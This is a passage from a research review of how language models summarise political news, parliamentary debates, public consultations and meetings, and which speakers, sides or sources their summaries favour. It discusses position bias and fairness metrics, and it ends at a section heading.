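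Human ratings are a better measure of whether models state positions correctly. *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives* uses 907 sets of opinion pieces from The Flip Side, a publication that presents left-wing and right-wing views on current issues. A model is given about ten passages from both sides, mixed together, and has to write one sentence on what the left thinks and another on what the right thinks. On the Hollywood strike, for example, the left backed the strikers because AI threatened jobs, and the right blamed the industry's troubles on its embrace of left-wing politics. A model that confused the passages would attribute one side's argument to the other.

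Six political science students rated 40 left-wing and 40 right-wing summaries. They gave GPT-4o (the May 2024 version) an average of 3.2 for conveying the side's position, compared with 2.9 for The Flip Side's own summaries and 2.4 for Mistral 7B. GPT-4o also scored higher than the human writers on conveying how strongly each side held its view and how far its members agreed. But its summaries were about twice as long, so they had more room for such detail.

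The automatic scores for the same task are much less favourable, and the paper concludes from them that all the models struggle to stay faithful to the intended side. On AlignScore, which checks whether a text supports a summary, GPT-4o scored 41 out of 100 for the left and 52 for the right. A sentence copied from the passages scored about 97, but copying guarantees support, and no single passage may support a sentence that combines five writers' opinions. The students' ratings are better evidence, and they suggest that a strong model of 2024 could usually tell the two sides apart.

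The automatic scores may themselves be politically biased. For most models, BERTScore and a similar measure gave higher scores to the left-wing summaries, while AlignScore and another measure of whether the source supports the summary gave higher scores to the right-wing ones. Simple word matching showed few differences between the sides. The two pairs of measures check different things, so bias in the scores is not the only possible explanation. Still, gaps of a point or two between left and right, like most of those that Li and colleagues found, could come from the scoring program.

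A summary can give every outlet a fair share and still be biased in how it represents the people in the news. *Bias in News Summarization* (Steen and Markert, 2023) looks at these people instead of the outlets or authors. It defines inclusion bias as a difference in how likely a summary is to mention people from different groups. If a man and a woman are equally important to an article, the summary should be equally likely to name either. Hallucination bias occurs when the people a model invents come disproportionately from one group. According to Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, Steen and Markert found that these invented people were mostly male.

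### Assistants that choose their own sources

In all these tests, researchers chose the articles. AI assistants that answer questions about the news find their own articles, and that selection can favour one side before the assistant writes its summary. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, studied this selection during the 2026 US midterm elections. On each of the last 18 days before the vote, they asked five models the same question about each of the 35 Senate races. They recorded more than 15,750 answers, along with the models' searches and the pages they cited.

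Two models answering the same question on the same day usually shared less than 10% of their sources. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites, and almost a fifth to the candidates' campaign sites. Claude almost never cited either. More than half of its citations were to news, and it also used Wikipedia and polls. The most cited news outlet was AP for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, PBS for Gemini and the *New York Times* for Grok.

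The differences began with the search terms. Claude looked up polls for 30% of its answers and the candidates' policies for 6%, whereas GPT and Gemini rarely looked up polls and searched mainly for policies. A campaign site presents a candidate's case in the candidate's own words, while a news report on the polls may include little about either side's policies.

Miyazaki and Thompson traced the sources but did not score the answers for balance, so their results don't show that any model favoured a party. But the assistants had so few sources in common that two of them could both represent their pages perfectly and still give a voter quite different accounts of the same race.

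## Who is left out of summaries of debates, meetings and consultations?

Summaries of debates often neglect people who speak in the middle or towards the end, and summaries of public consultations represent unusual opinions less well than common ones. The best evidence on debates comes from the European Parliament, where speaking order affected how well speakers were represented more than language did. Much less is known about whose contributions are left out of summaries of workplace meetings.

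A summary of a debate can also credit some arguments to the wrong people, even if it includes every argument. Voters may want to know which politician opposed a law. Such errors hardly matter in summaries of reviews, because a shopper doesn't need to know which buyer complained about the lid.

### Checking what a summary attributes to each speaker

Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, use an invented debate to show why ordinary scores don't detect this mistake. John supports spending more on doughnuts, Paul calls the proposal a waste of money, and Ringo wants pastries instead. The table gives the BERTScore for four summaries, first for the whole text and then for each speaker.

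| Summary | Whole debate | Speaker by speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's positions reversed | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Accurate paraphrase | 0.62 | 0.56 |

For the whole debate, the accurate paraphrase gets the lowest BERTScore. The summary that reverses two positions scores higher because it contains nearly all the right words, and BERTScore doesn't measure whether they are attributed to the right people. ROUGE-2, an older score that counts matching pairs of words, has the same fault to a greater degree, giving the reversed summary 0.58 and the paraphrase 0.07.

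The speaker-by-speaker method adds a step after one model has summarised the debate. A second model, Qwen3 30B, reads only the summary and extracts the issues, positions, arguments and proposals attributed to a particular speaker. BERTScore then compares this reconstruction with what the speaker originally said. If the summary leaves the speaker out, the reconstruction is empty and scores zero. If it attributes someone else's opinion to the speaker, the reconstruction should match poorly.

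Both faulty summaries now score below the paraphrase, but only by about 0.05. The averages also suggest that the method penalises omission more than misstatement. If each speaker in the faithful summary scores about 0.77, leaving out Ringo reduces his score to zero and the average to 0.51. For the reversed summary to average 0.50, John and Paul must still score about 0.37 each, even though their positions are reversed.

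Cunningham and colleagues separate omission from misstatement by splitting BERTScore into recall and precision. Recall measures how much of the original speech reappears in the reconstruction, so low recall indicates omission. Precision measures how much of the reconstruction the speech supports, so low precision indicates misstatement. They give an empty reconstruction a precision of 1, because a summary that leaves out a speaker contains nothing false about them. This is logical, but it means that a group the summaries often leave out will tend to look accurately reported. Calculating precision only for the speakers a summary mentions would test misstatement better.

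Three experts checked Qwen3's extractions for 30 speakers and judged 96% to be accurate and complete. When four different models did the extraction for 147 speeches, their scores had correlations of at least 0.74. These checks give good reason to trust the extraction, but they don't measure how reliably BERTScore detects a reversed position in a real speech, where the wrong version would still share most of its subject matter with the right one.

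### Early, middle and late speakers

The study used 1,242 speeches from 50 debates held in 2005 and 2006. Cunningham and colleagues chose this period because the Parliament later stopped publishing official translations of its transcripts. Five models from 2024 and 2025 summarised the debates: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Microsoft's Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) and Google's Gemma 3 (4 billion).

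To measure the effect of speaking order, the researchers fitted a curve for each model:

ln(μ / (1 − μ)) = β₀ + β₁x + β₂x²

Here μ is the expected score for a speech, and x is its place in the debate, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. A negative β₁ means scores fall after the start, and a positive β₂ means the fall slows or reverses later. For Claude Sonnet 4, the three coefficients are −0.174, −4.410 and 3.311. At the middle of the debate (x = 0.5), the right-hand side is about −1.55, which gives a score of 0.17. The table shows the same calculation for all five models.

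| Model | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that all the models under-represent speakers in the middle, but this best fits Phi-4 and Gemma 3, which favoured the end and left out many of the middle speakers completely. The two Claude models mainly favoured the start, and their scores recovered only slightly at the end. GPT-5's scores declined gently throughout, and its β₂ was not statistically significant, so there is no clear sign that it neglected the middle in particular. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly change any of these patterns.

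The choice of model affected scores more than the speaking order did. A speaker in the middle of a debate scored 0.42 with GPT-5, several times what the speaker in the best position scored with Gemma 3.

Some of the preference for early speakers may be reasonable. In the European Parliament, the member responsible for a report and the main speakers for the political groups usually speak before other members, so the opening speeches may contain more of what belongs in a summary. The curve does not account for a speaker's role or the length of the speech. The summaries supplied with broadcast interviews show a similar pattern. *MediaSum* (2021) reports that the words in these summaries appear more often near the start of CNN and NPR transcripts, and also near the end of NPR transcripts.

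But the importance of the opening speeches can't explain why Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favoured the end of the same debates. The middle speakers also seem unlikely to have said so little that a fair summary would leave out many of them. Sun, Delphin-Poulat and colleagues (2025), in *PoSum-Bench*, report that models summarising English and French conversations, including formal meetings and customer service calls, often give too much weight to the beginning or end. They argue that this does more harm in summaries of conversations than in summaries of news, because reporters put the main facts first, whereas the key point of a meeting often comes halfway through.

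### Language and party

The models also represented speakers of less widely used languages less faithfully, although speaking order had a larger effect. Cunningham and colleagues sorted the Parliament's languages into four levels by the number of Wikipedia articles in each, as a rough guide to how much text in that language the models had learned from. In the Claude models' summaries, speakers of languages other than English were at a clear disadvantage. For Phi-4 and Gemma 3, scores in the middle of a debate were already so low that the researchers could not detect an effect of language there.

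The disadvantage remained even when the models worked from the official English translations, which the researchers had not expected. They suggest the translations had lost information, partly because the Parliament often translated a speech into a common language first and then from that language into others.

The gap could also come from the scoring. BERTScore always compared the English reconstruction with the speech in its original language, so an English speech was compared with English text in the same language, while an Estonian speech was compared with English text across languages. The program may compare texts less accurately in languages that were less common in its training data. This would produce a gap whether or not the summarising model had used a translation, and the study found a gap in both cases. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge the program's limitations and the small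 number of speeches in the rarest languages. Also scoring each reconstruction against the official English translation would help to show how much of the gap is real.

The party results are also less general than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, left-of-centre parties were better represented "across all models", but the detailed results report this only for the two Claude models and Phi-4. With Phi-4, the difference appeared only after a stepwise method had reduced the effect of speaking order. The ordinary summaries by Phi-4 and Gemma 3 left out too many speakers for any party difference to show.

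The Claude models' summaries had higher recall for left-of-centre speakers, meaning they included more of what those speakers had said. Cunningham and colleagues therefore attribute the bias mainly to omission rather than misstatement. The recall result supports omission as a cause, but the evidence against misstatement is weaker, because a summary can score well on precision by leaving things out, and the method penalises reversed positions fairly lightly.

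The party comparison controls for speaking order but not for language or speech length. If one group's members spoke English more often or made shorter speeches, which are easier to cover fully, that group could appear favoured for reasons unrelated to its politics. The result is also the opposite of what Li and colleagues found for news, where all thirteen models covered left-leaning articles least. Neither study is a reliable basis for predicting which side a model will favour in another parliament.

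### Why nearly every debate summary fails the proportional test

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether a summary represents all speakers equally accurately. Zhang and colleagues instead apply the proportional standard to segments of US Supreme Court arguments and Intelligence Squared debates, treating each speaker as a group. All eight models they tested on these segments did very badly.

| Model (2023 or earlier) | Supreme Court: BUR | Supreme Court: UER | Intelligence Squared: BUR | Intelligence Squared: UER |
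|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.8% | 4.6 | 87.7% | 6.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 96.6% | 4.6 | 84.5% | 6.1 |
| text-davinci-003 | 97.4% | 5.3 | 87.2% | 7.2 |
| PaLM 2 | 97.7% | 5.7 | 89.3% | 8.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 97.4% | 4.9 | 84.4% | 6.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 95.5% | 4.6 | 86.0% | 6.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.9% | 4.7 | 85.7% | 6.6 |
| Alpaca | 98.0% | 8.8 | 91.1% | 9.0 |

BUR, the percentage of unfair summaries, tends to rise with the number of speakers even if the model treats each speaker equally well, because a summary counts as unfair if any speaker gets less than 80% of their share. If each speaker had a 30% chance of falling short, independently of the others, 51% of summaries with two speakers would be unfair, compared with 83% with five speakers and 97% with ten.

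A short summary may be unable to pass when many people speak. If ten people speak for the same length of time, each needs at least 8% of the summary, but a summary with eight facts, each from a single speaker, must leave out at least two of them. Both collections include segments with ten speakers, so some summaries will have had this problem.

The area under the tolerance curve (AUC) is more informative here, because it estimates what fraction of their share the worst-treated speaker lost. For GPT-4's Supreme Court summaries, the average loss was 25% by word matching, 32% by BERTScore and 41% by BARTScore. For Intelligence Squared, it was 31%, 43% and 48%. By all three methods, the worst-treated speaker lost more in the debates than in court, although the court summaries score worse on BUR. The losses are substantial, but much smaller than a reader might imagine after seeing only that 97%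 of the summaries were unfair.

Human annotators were no more lenient. They checked four models' summaries of ten Intelligence Squared segments and rated every summary unfair. When they counted facts instead, the share of unfair summaries ranged from 60% for text-davinci-003 to 100% for GPT-4. The number of speakers affects the annotators' verdicts in the same way, since they too had to check whether any speaker was underrepresented.

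Claude Instant was the only model given whole transcripts. Measured by word matching, 99% of its Supreme Court summaries and all of its Intelligence Squared summaries were unfair, and the worst-treated speakers lost about 40% and 33% of their shares respectively. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fairness is harder to maintain with long inputs. They may be right, but the comparison can't separate the effect of length from the effects of the model and the number of speakers, since a whole debate is also likely to have more speakers than a segment.

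Word counts are also a doubtful guide to what a debate summary should contain. A judge's one-line question can decide the direction of an argument, while a moderator may talk at length without expressing a view. Two debaters on the same side may make the same case, so a summary can represent their side well while quoting only one of them. BUR treats leaving out the moderator the same as leaving out the only person who raised an objection, although for most readers only the second omission is harmful.

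### Two kinds of minority in public consultations

Readers of a consultation summary need to know if it has missed something, though most don't need to know who said what. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tests 18 models for such omissions, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. For each of the ten questions in DeliberationBank, the models summarised samples ranging from 10 opinions to all 300. DeliberationJudge, the small model trained on human ratings, scored each summary against each opinion on the same four criteria the human raters used.

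The overall scores were close together, from 0.55 for Qwen3 0.6B to 0.62 for GPT-5 mini. They rose as the number of opinions increased from 10 to about 100 and then levelled off.

To study minorities, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions: whether the Trump administration's tariffs would have a positive or negative impact, and how AI had changed people's lives. Participants also said whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the United States. Those who answered yes formed the self-described minority, and those who answered no or were unsure formed the majority.

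The self-described minority scored lower with every model, by as much as 0.08 on tariffs and by about 0.02 on AI. When training the judge, the researchers had compressed a scale of −1 to 7 into one of 0 to 1, so a gap of 0.08 equals about 0.6 points on the five-point scale that human raters used, and a gap of 0.02 equals less than 0.2 points.

The researchers also looked for statistically unusual opinions. A program converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then looked for answers far from their nearest neighbours. For tariffs, it searched separately among people who were positive, negative and neutral, and picked the most unusual tenth of each group, so it found people with unusual reasons rather than people on the less popular side. For AI, it first sorted the answers into eight topics and searched within each.

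Most models also represented these unusual opinions less well, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. The same test on all ten original questions gave an average gap of 0.036. The 18 models ranged only from 0.031 to 0.040, so choosing a different one would do almost nothing to close the gap.

Any small group might score differently from the rest by chance, so the researchers also tested random groups of the same size. The random groups' scores differed from everyone else's by only 0.001 to 0.002, so chance is unlikely to explain the larger gaps.

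The two minorities hardly overlap. On tariffs, the program picked 108 unusual opinions. The published overlap figures imply that about 110 people described themselves as a minority and that 18 were in both groups. If the two groups were unrelated, about 12 would be in both by chance.

One reason is that participants had to guess what other people thought. One participant believed they held a minority opinion in saying that the effect of the tariffs was uncertain and more data was needed, but many others said the same. Another self-described minority opinion came from someone who felt alone and unsupported and used AI to talk about post-traumatic stress. Using AI for support was a common theme, but this person's circumstances may have made the opinion feel unusual.

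People with unusual answers often didn't realise they were unusual. One wrote that tariffs help to restart conversations about race, and another used AI for help with brewing kombucha, but neither thought they held a minority view. The search method also separates people with unusual answers from those who believe they are in the minority. Someone who supported tariffs for the usual reasons might correctly believe that most Americans disagreed, but the program would not identify their answer as unusual.

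The paper suggests that a model may overlook self-described minorities because these people often express themselves less confidently or clearly, and that models pass over unusual reasons because they focus on common patterns. Both explanations are plausible, but the study doesn't test them. The judge could also contribute to the gap by giving low scores to any opinion that is vague or unlike the ones it learned from, even when the summary includes that opinion. The random control can't rule this out, because random opinions aren't especially vague or unusual.

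Whether the gap is unfair depends on the standard. Under the proportional standard, one kombucha brewer among 1,000 people deserves a thousandth of the summary, so a good summary would represent that answer less well than a common one. The gap is more worrying if a consultation is meant to find problems officials hadn't thought of. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* measures the gap but doesn't show which of the missing opinions would have helped a policymaker. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that models should represent minority views faithfully even while working towards a majority position.

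That paper also cites the DeliberationBank study as evidence that summaries depend on the order of the opinions. The study's introduction lists order bias among its findings, but its appendix reports that an opinion's position in the list had no consistent effect on its score. In that test, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3 30B each summarised the first 500 and then all 1,000 opinions on the two questions.

This may not contradict the results from the European Parliament. In a consultation, an opinion in the middle of the list probably resembles several others near the beginning or end, so a summary can represent it without drawing on it. A member of parliament, however, scores zero unless the summary identifies them, by name or otherwise. A model could therefore neglect the middle equally in both tasks, and only the parliamentary test would reveal it.

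### Conversations and workplace meetings

Summaries of conversations can contain errors that a measure of balance won't catch. *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) divides these errors into ten types and illustrates them with a chat in which a user asks an AI assistant for a steak and mushroom recipe.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong order of turns | The summary swaps the last two turns |
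| Missed turn | It skips the assistant's final question |
| Wrong speaker | It says that the assistant found the recipe "yummy", when the user did |
| Assumed identity | It calls the user "she" without evidence |
| Claim presented as fact | It says that the assistant looked up a recipe, when the assistant only said so |
| Wrong link | Roasted beets and potato salad become roasted potato and beet salad |
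| Changed meaning | The mushrooms become tofu |
| Invented remark | The user also asks for a side of greens |
| Invented explanation | The user was probably hungry |
| Missed detail | The potato salad disappears |

Human annotators looked for these errors in 192 summaries written by Llama 3.3 70B. They found that 29.7% of the summaries left out at least one turn, usually from the middle of the conversation. Some detail was missing from 73.4%, but Ramnath and colleagues consider that test unrealistically harsh, since a summary has to leave out details. About 70% contained at least one misstatement or invention.

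In 20.8% of the summaries, the model presented a speaker's statement as fact. This is harmless when someone says that they like mushrooms, but it matters in a debate. If a minister says that a policy has created jobs and the opposition denies it, a summary that states "The policy has created jobs" favours the minister, even if it gives both speakers equal space.

These were conversations of 4 to 20 turns between one person and an AI assistant, so the percentages may not apply to meetings. The model had only two speakers to tell apart, and the labels "Human" and "Assistant" were unlikely to prompt assumptions about anyone's identity. The annotators found no such assumptions.

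The problem does occur in real meetings, where participants have names. Asthana, Hilleli and colleagues (2025), in *Summaries, Highlights, and Action Items*, asked seven Microsoft employees to try an experimental system on their own work meetings. It used the wrong pronoun for four of the seven, and did so more often for people with non-Western names. Some felt excluded as a result, while others considered it a minor error.

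The system offered two kinds of recap. The highlights version picked out individual remarks as key points or tasks and summarised each with a little of the surrounding conversation. The other version divided the whole meeting into chapters, with short summaries that opened to show the transcript. The highlights were quicker to read but captured differing viewpoints less well. One participant's team had argued about how to prepare a paper before deciding to use a smaller dataset, and the participant complained that there were "No notes about any of that discussion". The chapters helped people better understand how the group had reached its decisions.

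A recap that keeps only decisions and tasks will tend to leave out the people who argued against them. That may be acceptable to someone checking what to do next, but a colleague who missed the meeting could wrongly conclude that everyone agreed. Asthana and colleagues had seven participants and used a system built partly on older, smaller models, so they can show that such failures happen but not how common they are in current products.

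Larger tests of meeting summaries usually measure missing content rather than missing speakers. *What's Wrong?* (2024) distinguishes total omission, where a summary leaves out a key topic, from partial omission, where it mentions the topic without enough detail. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025) also scores GPT-4o's omissions for each summary as a whole. Neither score shows whether junior staff, quiet participants or people who disagreed were more likely to be left out. Researchers could find out by applying the speaker-by-speaker method from the European Parliament to meetings.

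A summary may misrepresent a person even when it covers no one else. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) examines how openly available models summarise interviews in which people tell their life stories. It reports differences by race and gender that larger models did not necessarily reduce. Psychologists who read the summaries also found that the models underplayed emotionally important events and made experiences sound more positive than the speakers had. Measuring how much space each person gets would not detect these distortions, because each interview has only one person to represent.

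## Why do models favour some sources?

The order of the sources is the best-tested cause. In several experiments, a source had more influence on the summary when it came first, although some models didn't show this effect. Experiments also show that the size of the majority and further training can change a summary's balance. Most of the evidence for the other suspected causes is correlational, so something else may explain the pattern.

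| Possible cause | Did researchers vary it directly? | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the input | Yes, several times | The first source often gains, but not with every model |
| Size of the majority | Yes, with film reviews | Summaries react too little to moderate changes |
| Repetition across sources | No | Points that more sources make appear more often |
| Length of a source | No | The apparent advantage of long sources comes mostly from the scoring |
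| Unusual or hesitant wording | No | Such opinions score slightly lower |
| Language | Partly, by using translations | The disadvantage remains after translation |
| Training | Yes | Further training can increase or reduce an imbalance |

The first source may get more space because it deserves more, as the opening speeches in the European Parliament may have done. Experiments rule out this explanation by moving the same source to a different position.

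### Moving an article to the front

*Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (Ma, 2025) tested whether the order of sources affects a summary, using 120 articles about abortion from six American news outlets. Ma labelled each article as supporting abortion rights, neutral or opposed, and grouped them into 40 sets of three, with one article of each kind and all three similar in length. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised each set six times, once for each possible order of the articles. Ma instructed it to write a neutral overview of 150 to 220 words that fairly represented all sides.

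Ma then compared each summary with each of its three articles, using BERTScore, ROUGE-L and SummaC. ROUGE-L measures how many words two texts share in the same order, and SummaC uses an entailment model to check whether the article supports the summary.

Summaries were closest to whichever article came first, as measured by BERTScore. Articles supporting abortion rights scored 0.038 higher when they came first than when they came second, and 0.028 higher than when they came third. The corresponding differences were 0.027 and 0.028 for neutral articles, and 0.024 and 0.021 for articles opposing abortion rights. Scores for second and third position did not differ significantly.

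An article's place explained about 7% of the variation in scores for supporting and neutral articles (η² = 0.072 and 0.071) and 4% for opposed ones (η² = 0.038). These figures probably make the effect look less consistent than it was. Some articles resemble any summary of their set more than others do. Each article appeared equally often in each place, but Ma's test still counted those differences as unexplained variation.

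It is less clear what changed in the summaries. Ma suggests that the model adopted the first article's vocabulary and line of argument. Borrowed vocabulary should also raise ROUGE-L, which tended to be higher for the first article, but not significantly. SummaC showed no significant effect either, so there is no good evidence that the model took more facts from the first article. Ma did not ask people whether the summaries seemed slanted, and tested only one model on one topic.

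### Grouping tweets by dialect

Olabisi and Agrawal (2024), in *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization*, tested the effect of order on much shorter texts. They used 25 topics, each with 30 tweets in African-American English, 30 in what the dataset calls Hispanic-aligned language and 30 in White-aligned language. Seven models summarised each topic in five sentences, first with the tweets in mixed order and then with the tweets grouped by dialect, starting with a different dialect each time. A program scored how similar each summary was to each group's tweets.

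Each dialect appeared first, second and third once across the three grouped versions. Averaging the published scores by position therefore separates the effect of position from that of dialect.

| Model | First group | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRIMERA | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| BART | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| T5 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| LED | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| PEGASUS | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
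| GPT-3.5 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.35 |

Olabisi and Agrawal write that all the models favoured the group placed first, but Claude 3 Opus barely did. The other six showed the same pattern as Ma's results, favouring the first group and treating the second and third about equally.

Mixing the tweets reduced the average gap between the best and worst represented dialects from between 0.09 and 0.14 to 0.04. Ordinary quality scores hardly changed, so a summary can score just as well while drawing on a different group. This may be why earlier researchers saw little sign of a problem. *Open Domain Multi-document Summarization* (2022) reports that shuffling the inputs of older summarising systems significantly changed quality on only one dataset.

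The order of the sources can also change a summary's conclusion. DeYoung and colleagues shuffled the reviews of each film 100 times, or ten times for GPT-4, and found that the sentiment of the summaries varied. In their medical data, reordering the trials sometimes changed whether the summary reported a significant treatment effect. GPT-4's summaries varied less than those of most other models, and some of that variation may have been ordinary randomness in its output.

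### Do models neglect the middle?

Neither Ma nor Olabisi and Agrawal found an advantage for the last source, but Ravaut, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models*, report one for some models. They tested GPT-3.5 and five open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. In one experiment, each input contained five news articles or seven scientific texts. One document was relevant and the rest were unrelated, all were labelled as such, and the prompt asked for a summary of the relevant one only. The researchers tested the relevant document in every position.

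Summaries were generally worst when the relevant document was in the middle of the input. XGen 7B and Mistral 7B did best when it came first, Flan-UL2 when it came last, and GPT-3.5 and the two Llama 2 models when it was at either end. GPT-3.5's summaries were coherent wherever the document was, but they were less informative and less faithful to the document when it was in the middle. The task partly tests whether a model can find the right document, so a model could fail at it and still balance several relevant sources well.

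In a second experiment, Ravaut and colleagues replaced every document except the first and last with unrelated text. Llama 2 13B kept 98% of its average score on the scientific texts, and GPT-3.5 kept 90% on the news articles. They conclude that models largely ignore the middle. But articles about the same event repeat one another, so the first and last may contain most of what a summary needs, and even a model that used every document might lose little when the middle ones were replaced.

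All these models are old, but *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on a related task. Each model received a question and 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and the test was repeated with that document in five different positions. In English, accuracy in the best and worst positions differed by 6.8 percentage points for the small Qwen3 1.7B, but by only 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. There were 500 questions, so 2.1 points is about ten questions, which could be chance. Position had almost no effect on models that reasoned at length before answering.

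These results suggest that the best models of 2026 can find a fact almost anywhere in a set of documents, but they don't show whether the models summarise those documents evenly. To write a summary, a model must choose among sources that are all relevant, which it doesn't have to do when a question has one right answer in one document. A model could find every fact in the third article and still base its summary mainly on the first.

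### Why two studies found no effect

Two studies of summaries report that order made no meaningful difference, but neither is strong evidence against the experiments above. In Huang and colleagues' study of political news, 13 open models summarised the same events with a left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning article first, or with the articles in random order. The researchers compared each of the first three arrangements with the random order on five scores, and none of the 195 tests was significant.

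These scores can't show which side gained. Suppose that putting a left-leaning article first produces a summary that is 45% left, 20% centre and 35% right, and that putting a right-leaning one first swaps the left and right shares. Changing the order moves ten points from one side to the other, but the gap between the largest and smallest shares is 25 points both times, and the distance from an evenly mixed input is also the same.

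The tests were probably also insensitive. If order had no effect, about ten of the 195 tests should still reach significance by chance, and the average p-value should be about 0.5, but it was 0.61. This is probably because the tests treated summaries of the same events as unrelated, so differences between events hid small effects of order.

The other negative result comes from the consultation test in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, which measured how well the summaries represented the comments at each place in the lists and averaged the scores in blocks of 20. The paper's appendix does not describe any shuffling of the comments.

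This test could miss a strong preference for early comments. Suppose a model read only the first 100 of 1,000 comments on tariffs. Those 100 would probably include all the common opinions, so its summary would represent people at the end of the list about as well as people at the beginning. This is plausible because scores in the same study stopped improving once the models had about 100 opinions to summarise.

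The length and number of sources could therefore explain why the findings differ. Each of Ma's three articles had its own facts and framing, so no other article could fully replace it, whereas one short comment can often replace another. The way sources are grouped may also matter. Olabisi and Agrawal found that when tweets were in mixed order, the summaries did not draw more heavily on the early ones. A summary of a consultation might be less even if all the supporters of a policy were listed before its opponents than if the two groups were mixed. Researchers could test this by reordering the same comments.

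### The size of the majority

Models respond to the number of sources on each side, but not in proportion. DeYoung and colleagues took films with mixed reviews and deleted 10% of the positive ones, then 20%, and so on until none were left. They then did the same with the negative reviews.

Most of the models' summaries jumped between clearly positive and clearly negative instead of shifting gradually with the mix of reviews, and only a large change in the mix moved them from one to the other. A model that behaves this way will exaggerate a small majority and then hardly react as the majority grows. This could be part of the reason summaries of Amazon reviews favour the majority opinion.

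GPT-4 did worse on these altered sets than on the originals. The correlation between the share of positive reviews and the sentiment of its summaries was 0.68, compared with 0.90 when it had all the reviews. DeYoung and colleagues speculate that models may have memorised the original summaries during training. If GPT-4 had memorised a summary saying that critics loved a film, its new summary might still be too positive after their praise was removed from the prompt.

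The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the majority's size, because deleting a positive review also removes its points. Researchers could separate the two effects by deleting only reviews whose points also appear in the remaining reviews.

### Repetition, length and wording

The effect of repetition is hard to separate from the effect of majority size, since a larger group has more chances to repeat itself. Huang, Laban and colleagues found that models were more likely to include an answer if more news articles gave it. But journalists may repeat a fact because it is important, in which case a good summary should include it. None of these researchers tried adding the same complaint to several reviews that were already negative, which would increase repetition without changing the number of unhappy buyers.

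There is even less evidence that models favour longer sources. AI search engines appeared to neglect short web pages mostly because of how the researchers scored long ones. Ma matched the lengths of the articles, so length can't explain the advantage of being placed first, but this also means the study didn't test the effect of length. Huang and colleagues found that summaries of long inputs were slightly less faithful than summaries of short ones. However, they grouped inputs by total length, so their results don't show whether models favour a long article over a short one in the same input.

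The evidence on unusual and hesitant opinions has a similar problem. In the consultation study, unusual opinions were by definition repeated by few other people, so their lower scores could be due to either the lack of repetition or an aversion to unusual ideas.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* suggests that models may under-represent people who described themselves as a minority because their comments are few as well as hesitantly worded. Rewriting the comments in a more confident tone, without changing their content or number, would show whether hesitancy matters.

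Dialect may matter too. When the tweets were in mixed order, Claude 3 Opus's summaries had a similarity of 0.37 to the White-aligned tweets, 0.35 to the Hispanic-aligned ones and 0.32 to those in African-American English. The ranking was the same whichever group came first, so the order of the tweets can't explain it. GPT-3.5 had the same ranking on the mixed tweets, while BART, PEGASUS and PRIMERA showed almost no gap between groups. The two chat models may give less weight to some dialects, or they may rewrite everything in standard English, which is closer in style to the White-aligned tweets even if the summary covers every group's points equally.

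### Language and training

In the European Parliament, speakers of less widely used languages remained at a disadvantage even when the models read official English translations, so the original language of the text can't be the whole explanation. Li, Li and colleagues found that place matters slightly more outside English. Across their eight models, the gap between the best and worst places averaged 3.1 points in English, 4.0 in Chinese and 4.6 in both Arabic and Spanish. They tested each language separately, so their results don't show that a model would favour an English source over an Arabic one in the same input.

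Models' political leanings probably come partly from training. When different models summarised the same balanced sets of news articles, Gemma's larger models leaned right and the smallest Qwen model leaned left. The articles can't explain this difference because they were the same for every model, although the classifier may have reacted to each model's style. In a more direct test by Huang, Fayek and Zhang, further training on existing summaries made BART Large's summaries lean much further left.

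Training may also teach a model to favour early sources. *Open Domain Multi-document Summarization* suggests that this happened on the one dataset where shuffling the documents reduced quality. Giving earlier documents more weight would help only while the most useful ones came first, so shuffling them would make the summaries worse.

Instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests, seems to weaken position bias, the preference for text in certain places in the input. Ravaut and colleagues found a stronger position bias in base models, which have not had this training, than in the instruction-trained versions.

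Preference training can also make summaries fairer. This method shows a model pairs of outputs and trains it to produce the better one. Li and colleagues, who designed Equal Coverage and Coverage Parity, built a version called FairPO. They create the pairs by altering the set of sources, and adjust how much each pair counts during training to prevent the model from repeatedly favouring the same group. They report that FairPO produces fairer summaries than competing methods without a loss of quality.

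FairPO is designed to reward fairness, whereas ordinary preference training rewards whatever people or other models rate highly. If raters prefer a confident verdict to a list of disagreements, ordinary preference training could make summaries less balanced. Comparing the same model's summaries before and after this training would test that.

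## Does asking for balance in the prompt help?

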